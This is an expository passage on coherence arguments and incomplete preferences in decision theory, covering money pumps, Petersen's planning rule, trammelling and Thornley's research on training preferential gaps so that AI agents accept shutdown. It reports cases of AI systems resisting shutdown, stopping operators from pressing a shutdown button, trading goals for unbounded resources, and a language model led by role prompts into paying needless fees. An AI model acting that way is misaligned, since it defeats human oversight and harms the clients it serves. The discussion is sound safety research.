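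Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this problem with a rule about plans. A plan says what the agent will do at every point it might reach, including after any chance event. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts:

- The agent discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, and then every plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
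- It may follow any plan that remains, unless another acceptable plan was better at an earlier point.

At the two doors, the plan that ends in A⁻ is worse from the start than the plan that ends in A, so the agent never follows it. The second part of the rule only breaks ties, so following it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if nobody can force it into a sure loss and it never drifts into one or passes up a sure gain. The results depend on how the agent plans.

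| How the agent plans | Choices covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It looks only one step ahead and uses only the first part of the rule | No chance events | Nobody can force a sure loss on it, but it may drift into one |
| It picks an acceptable plan now and may reconsider later | Chance events allowed, if their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do after them | It is invulnerable |
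| It uses backward induction | Chance events allowed, even if their probabilities depend on its later plans | It is invulnerable |
| It picks a plan and always carries it out | Chance events allowed | It is invulnerable by construction |

The third row includes puzzles in which someone predicts what the agent will do and sets up its options accordingly. The proofs assume a finite series of choices, which can be of any length or complexity. For chance events, they also assume that the agent's preferences don't change and that it has exact probabilities. The preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as no chain of preferences and indifferences that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point.

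Petersen also proves that the first part of the rule isn't enough for an agent that uses backward induction. Without the second part, which takes earlier plans into account, such an agent may end up with less than it could have had.

Thornley's policy and these theorems together refute the claim that every agent that is not an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility function, yet it can avoid dominated strategies altogether. In economics, Mandler (2025) similarly concludes in *The Rationality of Choice* that, however we define preferences, an agent can violate completeness or transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off.

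### Does such an agent act as if its preferences were complete?

Critics reply that Thornley's agent avoids the pump only by behaving like an agent with complete preferences. Once it has swapped the egg for the album, it always turns down A⁻. If we define preference by choice, as Bales does, the agent now prefers the album to A⁻, so adopting the policy closes the gap in its preferences. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds as a model of how AI systems behave, and on this definition his suspicion looks reasonable.

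John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related objection in the discussion of Petersen's article. He thinks the agent somehow picks a plan at the start, then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. A completion of incomplete preferences keeps all the strict preferences and fills the gaps. Wentworth objects that the rule makes the agent adopt a completion immediately instead of preventing it from adopting one.

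Thornley answers that an observer can still detect the gap by applying the sweetening test to the agent's choices. Suppose we know that the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

1. We offer the egg or the album, and the agent takes the egg. So it does not prefer the album.
2. We offer to swap the egg for the album, and it accepts. So it does not prefer the egg.
3. We offer to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. An indifferent agent would accept, because a dollar is enough to tip the balance. If this agent refuses, it has a gap.

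We need to start with some knowledge of the agent's preferences. Thornley concedes that without it, we can describe any behaviour as maximizing some utility function. But then we learn very little from the fact that a maximizer might have behaved the same way.

Petersen uses a similar pair of choices to show that completions predict badly. When offered A, A⁺ and B, the agent will take either A⁺ or B. Complete preferences fit this choice only if the agent is indifferent between A⁺ and B. It would then prefer B⁺ = (2, 11), an album better than B, to A⁺, and would be certain to take B⁺ when offered A⁺, B and B⁺. But the agent might take A⁺, and incomplete preferences predict both choices correctly.

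In a part of the article they wrote together, Petersen and Eric Chen respond to Wentworth's objection by distinguishing what an agent may do, what it must do and what it actually does. Their example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along, and tomorrow it might go to the water.

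The critics are right about a single run of choices. If an agent foresees its whole future and makes one plan for it, everything it does will fit some completion of its preferences, and an observer of that run alone may be unable to tell it from a maximizer. The difference appears across separate runs, and in what the agent will make sacrifices for. Thornley points out that we could require more than reliable choice before we call something a preference. An agent that really preferred the album to A⁻ would also take opportunities to make the album more likely and A⁻ less likely, while an agent that merely follows the policy has no reason to do so.

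Thornley cares about this because he hopes to use gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If a system has a gap between outcomes where someone presses its shutdown button and outcomes where nobody does, it should not use resources to make either more likely. Wentworth worries that the system might settle on a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agrees that gaps are not enough to prevent this, and notes that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions. Wentworth grants that the behaviour Thornley wants would reveal a gap, since the system would give up resources for a better outcome among those with the button pressed, or among those without, but not to move from one group to the other. But he doubts that the gap would last in a capable agent.

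Another critic in the same discussion points out that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to plan across them. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A⁺. If it refuses the first swap because it has no preference between A and B, it misses A⁺, which it prefers to A. Petersen's rule therefore requires it to accept B, although it could then end up with either B or A⁺. The critic thinks this is a problem for shutdown, because a system might pass through outcomes it cannot compare in order to reach a better one. The agent still has no preference between B and A⁺, but the example shows that a gap between two options does not guarantee that an agent will be passive when choosing between them.

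### How many gaps survive

Each refusal narrows what the agent will accept later. After it has turned down the egg plus a dollar in Thornley's test, it will never swap the album for the egg alone, because the egg is worse than something it has refused. Thornley acknowledges that enough refusals will in effect make the agent's preferences complete. They reach that point when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent has refused something strictly better than one of the pair. Depending on the details, this might take a very long time or never happen.

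Petersen thinks the important question is whether later choices force the agent to favour one of two options it can't compare. He and Chen argue that this never happens if the agent knows what choices it may face, because it allowed for all of them when it made its plan. If it doesn't know, this can happen, but only when new options appear. Suppose the agent thinks it has a single choice between A⁺ and B, and takes B. It then discovers that it can swap B for A. It has already turned down A⁺, which is better than A, so it must keep B, although it has no preference between A and B.

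Petersen can put a limit on how many gaps close even when new options appear. The limit applies when options fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. For instance, someone might be able to rank flats in Paris and rank flats in Rome, but not compare a flat in one city with a flat in the other. However many flats they see, the choice between the best in Paris and the best in Rome stays open. There are always at least as many open options as there are classes.

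The egg and the album do not meet this condition, because the agent can compare each of them with an option scoring (1, 1), which is worse than both, but cannot compare them with each other. A weaker result, which does cover them, is that the choice between options with gaps between them stays open as long as the agent has met nothing better than any of them. A new option scoring (12, 12) would beat both the egg and the album, so the choice between them would no longer be open. Petersen proves these results only for series of choices without chance events, though he suspects that chance would make little difference.

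### Reading preferences off behaviour

If we define preferences by choice and say that an agent is indifferent whenever it might choose either option, completeness holds by definition. But the agent with the egg and the album is then indifferent between A and B, and between B and A⁺, while it prefers A⁺ to A. This violates transitivity, so still no utility function fits the agent's preferences.

Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which someone is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and the Boston trip for $1, but prefers the free Boston trip to the same trip for $1. He replies that this kind of indifference has the same weakness as a preferential gap, so his four-offer pump works against it too. But then Thornley's policy also blocks the pump, so calling the gap indifference doesn't change the disagreement.

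Philosophers have long used small improvements like Thornley's extra dollar to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions of rationality under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They add that the arguments may create a problem for rational choice only if the underlying preferences are complete. In the example above, the agent's choices make sense if its preferences are incomplete, and look inconsistent only if we assume they are complete.

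The same assumption affects how developers train AI systems on human judgements. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers from a language model. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will favour and guides further training. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the raters usually cannot say that two answers are incomparable. They prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices, because she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent that she finds two answers incomparable, so it has to treat her reversals as mistakes or as signs of a near tie.

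Better data could reveal some of these gaps. Researchers could let raters say that they cannot compare two answers, or improve one answer slightly and ask again. Even existing data on people's choices may be enough in some cases. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, which allows for options that a person cannot compare. They show that the number of people who chose each option can sometimes rule out that everyone's preferences are complete. This requires an instrumental variable (roughly, something that affects people's choices but is unrelated to their preferences). They apply their methods to data from the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

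## Whether an agent would complete its own preferences

An agent can have gaps in its preferences without facing sure losses, but it might still have a reason to fill them. John Wentworth once thought it had no such reason. In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, he described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, when someone offers it the other. No utility function over toppings fits this agent, yet nobody can pump money out of it. Wentworth suggested thinking of it as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade.

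In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw this view. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had persuaded Wentworth that a committee with vetoes misses gains that all its members want, and that the members can fix this by making a deal before trading starts. If that is right, an agent that can bind or rewrite itself has a reason to complete its preferences even when no trader is exploiting it.

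### A gain that vetoes block

Suppose that Mia and Tom share a flat and move only if neither objects. They know of three flats, which they score as follows, with Mia's score first:

- A = (3, 3)
- B = (4, 4)
- C = (1, 9)

Mia and Tom both like B better than A, so the household prefers B to A. But it has a preferential gap between C and each of the other flats, because Mia likes C least and Tom likes it most.

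They live in A, and the landlord rents B only to people who already live in C. Mia vetoes the move to C, which would lower her score from 3 to 1. Even if she agreed, Tom would veto the move from C to B, which would lower his score from 9 to 4. So they stay in A. They have lost nothing they had, but their strategy is dominated because two moves would have taken them to B, which both prefer to A.

Mia and Tom solve the problem by making a deal before the landlord offers them anything. Mia promises not to veto the move to C, and Tom promises not to veto the move to B. They end up in B, and each scores 4 instead of 3. The household now ranks B above C and C above A, so its preferences are complete.

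Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between some third option and either of them. They show that if a system's preferences are not strongly incomplete, its options fall into ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

### Randomized contracts

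A simple exchange of promises doesn't always benefit both sides. Suppose the landlord assigns the first flat at random, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. He then offers anyone in A a move to C, and afterwards offers anyone in C a move to B.

| Deal | Where Mia and Tom end up | Mia's average | Tom's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% A, 40% C | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 100% B | 4 | 4 |
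| Mia gives up her veto, and Tom gives up his with probability 0.6 | 60% B, 40% C | 2.8 | 6 |

Tom would turn down the second deal because it takes away his chance of living in C. In the third deal, they draw lots at the start to decide whether Tom keeps his veto. This leaves the chance of C at 40% and replaces a 60% chance of A with a 60% chance of B, which benefits them both.

The same method works for any strongly incomplete preferences. A system can add a preference for C over A with one probability, which makes C more frequent, and a preference for B over C with another, which makes C less frequent. Some pair of probabilities makes these effects cancel out, so that the system ends up with B more often, A less often and C exactly as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell infer that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because some such contract always improves on them. Only preferences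 that fit a utility function are stable. (This function ranks a finite list of states, so it doesn't by itself establish the independence axiom for lotteries.)

Wentworth and Lorell point out two difficulties. If Mia and Tom disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, though they might be able to use bets or insurance instead. It is also odd that Mia and Tom plan for the future when they make the deal but ignore it when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination can occur in practice. A designer might choose the preferences of a system that doesn't plan, or the preferences might be shaped by evolution or by stochastic gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps during training).

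### Sure losses and missed gains

Money pumps show how an agent can suffer a sure loss, whereas the household that stays in A passes up a sure gain. Soares and Wentworth argued about this difference in a conversation that Soares later wrote up as a dialogue.

Wentworth's example was a market in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Someone offers the market two deals:

1. Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
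2. Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice refuses the first deal and Bob refuses the second, so the market accepts neither. By accepting both, the market would have gained two peppers without losing anything. Wentworth thought that competition gives systems an obvious reason to stop others from draining their resources, but no similarly compelling reason to collect every such gain.

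Soares replied that Alice and Bob will take both deals if they are clever enough and want more peppers. Alice can give Bob one of the two extra peppers, so that each is one pepper better off. Sometimes they don't need such transfers. Suppose they know they will face one of two equally likely deals: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. They can agree in advance to accept whichever deal they are offered.

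Wentworth answered that the pancreas and the thalamus do not make side deals over the body's energy supply, and that much of the world consists of systems that only avoid being money-pumped. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he expected highly capable AI systems to take those gains. Most economists also deny that real markets behave like a single maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell respond that if markets don't, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

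The case for completion therefore requires a higher standard than money-pump arguments do. A trader cannot profit from the household in A, so it would not change because of exploitation by rivals. Only the household itself, or a designer who wants it to do as well as possible, could push it to change.

### An agent that looks ahead

Thornley accepts the higher standard but denies that an agent must complete its preferences to meet it. He and Petersen both blame the missed gain on the short-sighted veto rule, under which the household compares each flat only with the one it has.

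If a single agent has the same two scores and compares whole routes, as Petersen's rule requires, it will not stay in A when it could reach B. It moves to C and then either stays there or goes on to B. This avoids the dominated strategy without a contract, and the agent still has a preferential gap between B and C.

Wentworth objects that agents in the real world rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose that after the agent moves to C, there is a probability r that B becomes available, and the agent plans to take it if it does. The plan's average scores are:

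- first score: 4r + 1(1−r) = 1 + 3r;
- second score: 4r + 9(1−r) = 9 − 5r.

If r is 1/2, the averages are (2.5, 6.5), which is worse than A on the first score and better on the second, so the agent may stay or move. Once r reaches 2/3, moving is at least as good as staying on the first score and better on the second, so the agent moves.

A critic in the same discussion thought the agent should move even when r is 1/2. It will end up either in B, which is better than A, or in C, which is not worse. Thornley answers that this principle leads to a cycle of preferences. Take the agent that can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album, even if one of them becomes slightly better or worse:

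1. The album beats an even gamble between a slightly worse album and a slightly better egg, because it is better than the first and not worse than the second.
2. That gamble beats the egg, because the better egg beats the egg and the worse album is not worse than the egg.
3. By the same reasoning, the egg beats an even gamble between a slightly worse egg and a slightly better album.
4. That gamble beats the album, which completes the cycle.

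An agent that followed the critic's principle would therefore be open to the pumps that work on cyclic preferences.

Thornley also poses a dilemma for the claim that agents will complete their own preferences. If an agent knows that it can reach B, it can do so without completing its preferences. If it doesn't know, it will not notice that it missed B, so the loss gives it no reason to complete its preferences. He concludes that the contracts matter only where a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

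Even this designer needs to know which offers are more likely. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations:

- It can take the egg now, or take the album and later swap it for an egg plus a dollar.
- It can take the album now, or take the egg and later swap it for an album plus a dollar.

A short-sighted agent that takes the egg with probability p makes a mistake with probability p in the first situation and 1−p in the second. If the situations are equally likely, its overall chance of a mistake is ½p + ½(1−p) = ½, whatever p is, so the designer gains nothing by giving it a fixed preference. If the first situation has probability 0.6, the designer can reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.4 by making the agent always take the album. To reduce that chance further, the designer must make the agent look ahead, and then the agent no longer needs complete preferences.

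### Trammelling

An agent that looks ahead might still gradually lose the gaps in its preferences, because each refusal narrows what it will accept later. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that these refusals will add up until the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete.

Petersen's results show that trammelling is limited when new outcomes appear, provided that the options fall into classes the agent cannot compare with one another. No trammelling occurs if the agent discovers only new routes to outcomes it already knew about. The claim that trammelling never occurs when the agent knows what choices it might face relies on a conceptual argument rather than a proof.

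Wentworth suspects that trammelling and contracts are equivalent. He argues that if the subagents in a committee would trade with each other, a single agent with the same preferences would commit itself to acting as they would have agreed to act. Petersen replies that an agent following the right rule already does as well as it can by its own standards, so it never strictly prefers to make such a commitment.

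But this agent also has no clear reason to protect its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist losing that preference, because losing it would lead to choices the agent now considers worse. If it has a gap between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will choose X, which it already found acceptable. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He credits the philosopher Timothy L. Williamson with one possible answer: filling one gap affects the agent's choices between other options, and the agent may now consider some of those choices bad. Another is to train the agent to keep its current preferences. Without something like these, an agent could lose its gaps for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

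### Training gaps on purpose

Wentworth asked for an example of a capable agent whose choices reveal a stable gap in its preferences. Thornley proposes training such an agent so that it will accept being shut down. He defines a trajectory as the whole course of an agent's operation until it shuts down. The agent would have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

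Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much either one is improved. If the agent were merely indifferent between them, a small improvement to the longer one would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. The agent Thornley wants sorts trajectories into classes by length, so Petersen's limit on trammelling applies to it.

The agent should also refuse to give anything up to change when it shuts down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions that score the quality of a piece of work from 0 to 10. In one question, a language model can write a script that makes a later shutdown more likely but leaves less time for the work.

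| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

A model that maximizes expected score writes the script, but a model with Thornley's preferential gaps does not, because the script lowers the score at both possible shutdown times.

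The researchers produce the gaps by giving an agent a series of identical tasks and reducing its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. The agent cannot see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then working as well as possible within that length. Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), first tried this on simple agents that move around a grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural-network agents on unfamiliar grids and to four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

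Usefulness here is the share of the best possible score for the length the agent chose. On new grids, the agents trained this way were 11% or 17% more useful than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for usefulness. They also varied their choice of length much more than the conventionally trained models, scoring between 0.65 and 0.88 on a measure of randomness, compared with below 0.06.

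In questions like the one about the script, the new training reduced the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, compared with conventional training. When there was little to gain from influencing shutdown, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. Cullen and colleagues got these figures by rerunning their experiments in October 2026, after they found that some of their earlier results were partly due to the order of the options.

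In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this definition of usefulness leaves out a large loss. In his example, an agent on a grid runs for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. A conventional agent presses the button to collect more coins, while an agent with the gaps presses it only half the time. Both can get the maximum usefulness score, because each does as well as possible in the time it has. But if the two-step run offers 1 coin and the five-step run offers 100, the conventional agent collects 100 coins and the other averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more rewarding.

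Cullen and colleagues agree that the expected score is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent would have to prefer longer trajectories to do well on it, and might then resist shutdown. Thornley also expects deployed agents to face uncertain shutdown times more often than direct choices between trajectory lengths. When the shutdown time is uncertain, his agent would act like an expected-utility maximizer that was certain it couldn't affect when it shut down.

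The experiments give Wentworth part of what he asked for by showing that training can produce preference gaps in small models that still do their tasks well. But the language models answered multiple-choice questions and had no chance to revise their own preferences, so the results don't show whether a more capable agent would keep its gaps.

### What completion does to the size of a goal

Suppose that an agent does complete its preferences. If it judges lotteries by the average of each of its scores, then any coherent completion has to rank options by a weighted average of those scores, with a positive weight on each. Let w be the weight on the first score in the example of the flats, and 1−w the weight on the second. Then A is worth 3, B is worth 4 and C is worth w + 9(1−w) = 9 − 8w. The agent prefers B to A whatever the weight is, but the position of C varies:

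- if w is below 0.625, C comes first;
- if w is between 0.625 and 0.75, C comes between B and A, as it did after Mia and Tom's deal;
- if w is above 0.75, C comes last.

So the agent has settled on an exchange rate between the things it cares about. In general, its new utility function is

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where the weights add up to 1. If every component lies between 0 and 1, U does too. An agent whose components all have finite limits therefore cannot acquire an unbounded utility function by completing its preferences in this way.

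The result is very different if one component grows in proportion to some quantity. Suppose an agent cares about a local goal, which has a utility u between 0 and 1, and about x, the number of tonnes of matter it controls. It completes its preferences with a weight of only 0.001 on matter:

U = 0.999u + 0.001x

| Option | u | x | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve the local goal in full | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
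| Abandon it for 100 tonnes | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Abandon it for 1,000 tonnes | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Abandon it for 1,000,000 tonnes | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The local goal can never add more than 0.999 to the total, so the agent will give it up completely for anything over 999 tonnes of matter, or for a one-in-a-thousand chance of more than 999,000 tonnes. Giving matter a smaller weight only raises the threshold, which is (1−w)/w tonnes for a weight of w, or 999,999 tonnes for a weight of one in a million. The agent looks as if it cares almost entirely about its local goal until a choice involves enough matter to outweigh that goal.

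Before it completed its preferences, this agent had a preferential gap between achieving the local goal and controlling any amount of matter instead. It could have kept the local goal without going against its preferences, though it would have taken extra matter whenever doing so didn't compromise the goal. Completion can therefore make an agent much more willing to sacrifice other things for resources, but only if it already wanted ever more resources, without limit.

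The agent cannot avoid this by giving matter a weight of zero, because it would then lose its preference for more matter when the local goal is equally well served. It could instead put the local goal first and use matter only to break ties. Its preferences would then be complete, and it would keep every strict preference it started with. This ranking violates continuity, but neither Gustafsson nor Bales found a true money pump for that axiom. With this ranking, the agent would never give up any part of its local goal for matter, however much it was offered.

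## Context-dependent preferences and how outcomes are described

An agent might have no gaps in its preferences, because it can rank any two options whenever it has to choose, and still rank them differently on different occasions. Its preferences are then context-dependent. The ranking can change with the menu, the past, the wording of the choice, or a role that someone has assigned to the agent:

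- Menu: a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. From a plate with a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If the plate also holds a large slice, she takes the medium one.
- Past: a man who ate curry last night prefers pasta tonight, but if he had eaten pasta, he would prefer curry.
- Wording: a patient chooses an operation over tablets when his doctor tells him that 90% of patients survive it, and tablets over the operation when she tells him that 10% die.
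- Role: a language model picks bonds over shares when a user tells it to act as a cautious pension adviser, and shares over bonds when the user tells it to act as a hedge-fund manager.

In each case the chooser prefers X to Y in one setting and Y to X in another. No utility function that gives each option a single number fits these preferences. But whether the reversal can leave the chooser worse off depends on what we count as an outcome.

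### When a reversal leads to a loss

Suppose the guest has taken the small slice from the plate of two. Her host is about to bring out a large slice and then let her swap the small slice for the medium one. If she cares only about which slice she eats, she now prefers the small slice but expects to give it up later, so she will pay the host a penny to leave the large slice in the kitchen. Paying is a dominated strategy, because she could have kept the small slice for free by refusing the swap.

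A real guest would not pay. She would be glad to see the large slice, because she could then eat the medium one without looking greedy. What she cares about is the size of her slice and whether she leaves a larger one for someone else. Described this way, her preferences fit a utility function:

- a medium slice, with a larger one left on the plate: 2
- a small slice, with a larger one left on the plate: 1
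- the largest slice on the plate: 0

Both of her choices maximize this function, and the host has nothing to sell her.

The man who wants pasta is just as easy to understand, because curry two nights in a row is a different experience from curry after pasta. The patient is harder to defend. We could treat "an operation described by its survival rate" as a separate outcome, but he gets the same operation with the same risk either way. If someone showed him the two descriptions side by side, he might well consider his reversal a mistake.

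When a language model is assigned roles, it also matters whose view of the outcome we adopt. Suppose the model manages a client's savings and a dishonest broker can write its instructions. The broker tells it to act as a pension adviser, and it pays a fee to swap shares for bonds. He then tells it to act as a hedge-fund manager, and it pays another fee to swap the bonds back. The client owns the same shares as before and has paid two fees, although one could say that each character got what it wanted.

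### Apple, banana, carrot, apple

Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If only the food counts, its preferences are cyclic, and it has paid three pence to end up where it began.

Bales then describes the same trades differently. Perhaps the agent wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Suppose the right food at each time is worth 1, the wrong food is worth 0, and a penny is worth 0.01.

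| Plan | Food at times 1, 2 and 3 | Result if only the final food and money count | Utility if the time counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | Apple, apple, apple | An apple | 1 |
| Make only the first swap | Banana, banana, banana | A banana, 1p poorer | 0.99 |
| Make the first two swaps | Banana, carrot, carrot | A carrot, 2p poorer | 1.98 |
| Make all three swaps | Banana, carrot, apple | An apple, 3p poorer | 2.97 |

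Making all three swaps is worse than refusing them all if only the final food and money count. If the time counts too, making all three is the best plan available, and an agent that follows it is coherent.

Omohundro's example of the person who drives from San Francisco to Berkeley to Palo Alto and back again is ambiguous in the same way. A courier might drive the same loop every day, use the same amount of fuel and make a living from it, because being in Berkeley with a parcel to deliver there is a different outcome from just being in Berkeley. An observer who saw only the cars' movements could not tell which driver was wasting fuel.

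Adding the time to an outcome's description also means that the agent never faces some of the choices that might show its preferences to be inconsistent, because a trader who meets it at time 3 can't offer it a banana at time 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences held at a single moment between mutually exclusive outcomes. To find a cycle in a series of trades, an observer has to assume that the apple in the last trade is the same outcome as the apple in the first.

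This creates a dilemma for step 3 of the argument, the claim that we can infer something about an agent's behaviour from its coherence. If any difference in detail makes two outcomes distinct, every behaviour is coherent, so coherence rules nothing out. If only some differences count, coherence rules out some behaviour, but only given a premise about what the agent cares about.

### If whole histories count as outcomes

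Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took the fine-grained option to its limit in 2018. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. For any policy, Shah defines a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Every policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives the agent 1 at each step where it follows the policy and less where it departs from it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise points out that, whatever an agent has been observed to do, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

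The construction needs an adjustment when an agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose following the policy would end the run after two steps, for a score of 2. An agent might depart from the policy at the first step in a way that extends the run to ten steps, then follow the policy for the other nine and score 9. To prevent this, the function has to give 0 at every step after a departure.

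Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches, perhaps because its motors run on random numbers. It is not trying to twitch as much as possible, which might give it a reason to protect its power supply. If it breaks down one Tuesday and stops twitching, its utility function gives the highest score to breaking down that Tuesday. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it won't make any trades. Described this way, the robot is coherent, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense.

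Bales reaches the same conclusion about the third premise of the argument, which he calls Informativeness. Expected utility theory doesn't specify an agent's utilities or probabilities, so one can choose them to fit any behaviour. Even if we knew what an agent valued, we would still need to know something about its beliefs to predict what it would do. For example, someone who cares a great deal about money may still walk past a £20 note if they are certain it is fake. Bales suggests assuming that an advanced system's probabilities roughly match the evidence.

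Shah regards the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices concisely. A full list of an agent's pairwise choices among ten outcomes has 45 entries. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. Adding lotteries makes the number of possible choices infinite, but ten utilities are enough to predict them all. The theorem allows those utilities to be any ten numbers.

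Shah also imagines a universe without chance, where an AI system can predict everything perfectly. If powerful AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous there too. But without chance, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and any outcome can come first in such a ranking.

### If only some differences count

The obvious way to make coherence rule out some behavior is to assume that the agent cares only about the state of the world, not how it came about. Under that assumption, the agent with the apple has wasted three pence, and the courier needs a parcel to justify the trip. The theorem gives no reason to make this assumption, because it applies to any set of outcomes, including whole histories. The claim that an AI system will care only about states of the world therefore needs separate support.

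This premise is also stronger than it looks, because a complete description of the world at one moment includes records of the past, such as memories and account books. An agent could care about the past by caring about these records, and the circle of trades would again lead to a new outcome. Shah doubts that appealing to states of the world can rescue the argument unless we describe those states very coarsely, by the few features that matter to people. In the fruit example, these might be just the food and the money.

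Such coarse descriptions leave out things people care about. For instance, a photograph of the final position in a chess game doesn't show whether anyone cheated. An AI system's preferences could also depend on its own conduct. Imagine a trading system that gives utility 1 to making the most profitable trade if that trade is legal, utility 1 to making no trade if it is illegal, and utility 0 to anything else. This system is coherent and might make a lot of money. If we assumed that it cared only about profit, its refusal to break the law would look like a mistake.

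### Agents that already have goals

Several reviewers of Shah's argument accepted his reasoning but thought he was attacking a claim nobody had meant to make. They read Yudkowsky as already assuming an agent with goals for the world and using coherence to work out how it would pursue them. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* likewise starts from systems that have goals and act to accomplish them.

Shah agrees that coherence arguments describe how a goal-directed agent should act, and he thinks people will probably build such agents. He rejects the idea that the mathematics can show that they will be built without evidence about what people will build. This leaves less disagreement than the debate might suggest, but it means that a coherence argument cannot be the reason for expecting AI systems to have goals.

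One reviewer thought Shah understated how much coherence predicts in practice. The reviewer argued that once we treat food and energy as limited resources, coherence gives testable predictions even about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agrees, because when we study a particular system, it is often obvious which resources matter to it, and the theorems then make testable predictions.

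### Simple goals and good predictions

Ronny Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximizer. This would separate systems that really pursue goals from the twitching robot. It is easier to predict a chess program by looking for a winning move than by working through its code by hand. But a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly, and is much shorter than one that simulates the world and scores every action the robot might take. Shah's utility function doesn't help us predict the robot either, because we can't write it down without already knowing what the robot will do.

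Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than us to be best modelled as maximizers, or something close. We predict what such a system will do by imagining what we would do if we had its goal. For most goals, this includes getting more computing power and avoiding being switched off.

Shah objects that the best available model depends on how much the observer knows. Many people without technical training find it natural to think of their laptops as having goals, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez's comparison of program lengths avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on what a particular observer understands. The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount. Fernandez's view still doesn't derive goals from coherence, since the twitching robot is coherent but fails the test.

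Bales considers the possibility that advanced systems have fairly simple utility functions, either because these take less computation or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. There is also a good physical reason to expect some limit on their complexity. A system that responded to every history in an arbitrary way would need a separate instruction for each one. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any real system must follow a much simpler rule.

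Simplicity therefore excludes most of the utility functions that Shah's construction allows. But "always twitch" and "never lie" are both simple rules, so we can't infer from a preference for simplicity whether an agent will care about outcomes or about its own conduct. Shah makes the narrower concession that he would usually expect goal-directed behaviour from a system that contained an explicit utility function and maximized it, because anyone who writes such a function down has to keep it fairly simple.

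### Behaviour in other circumstances

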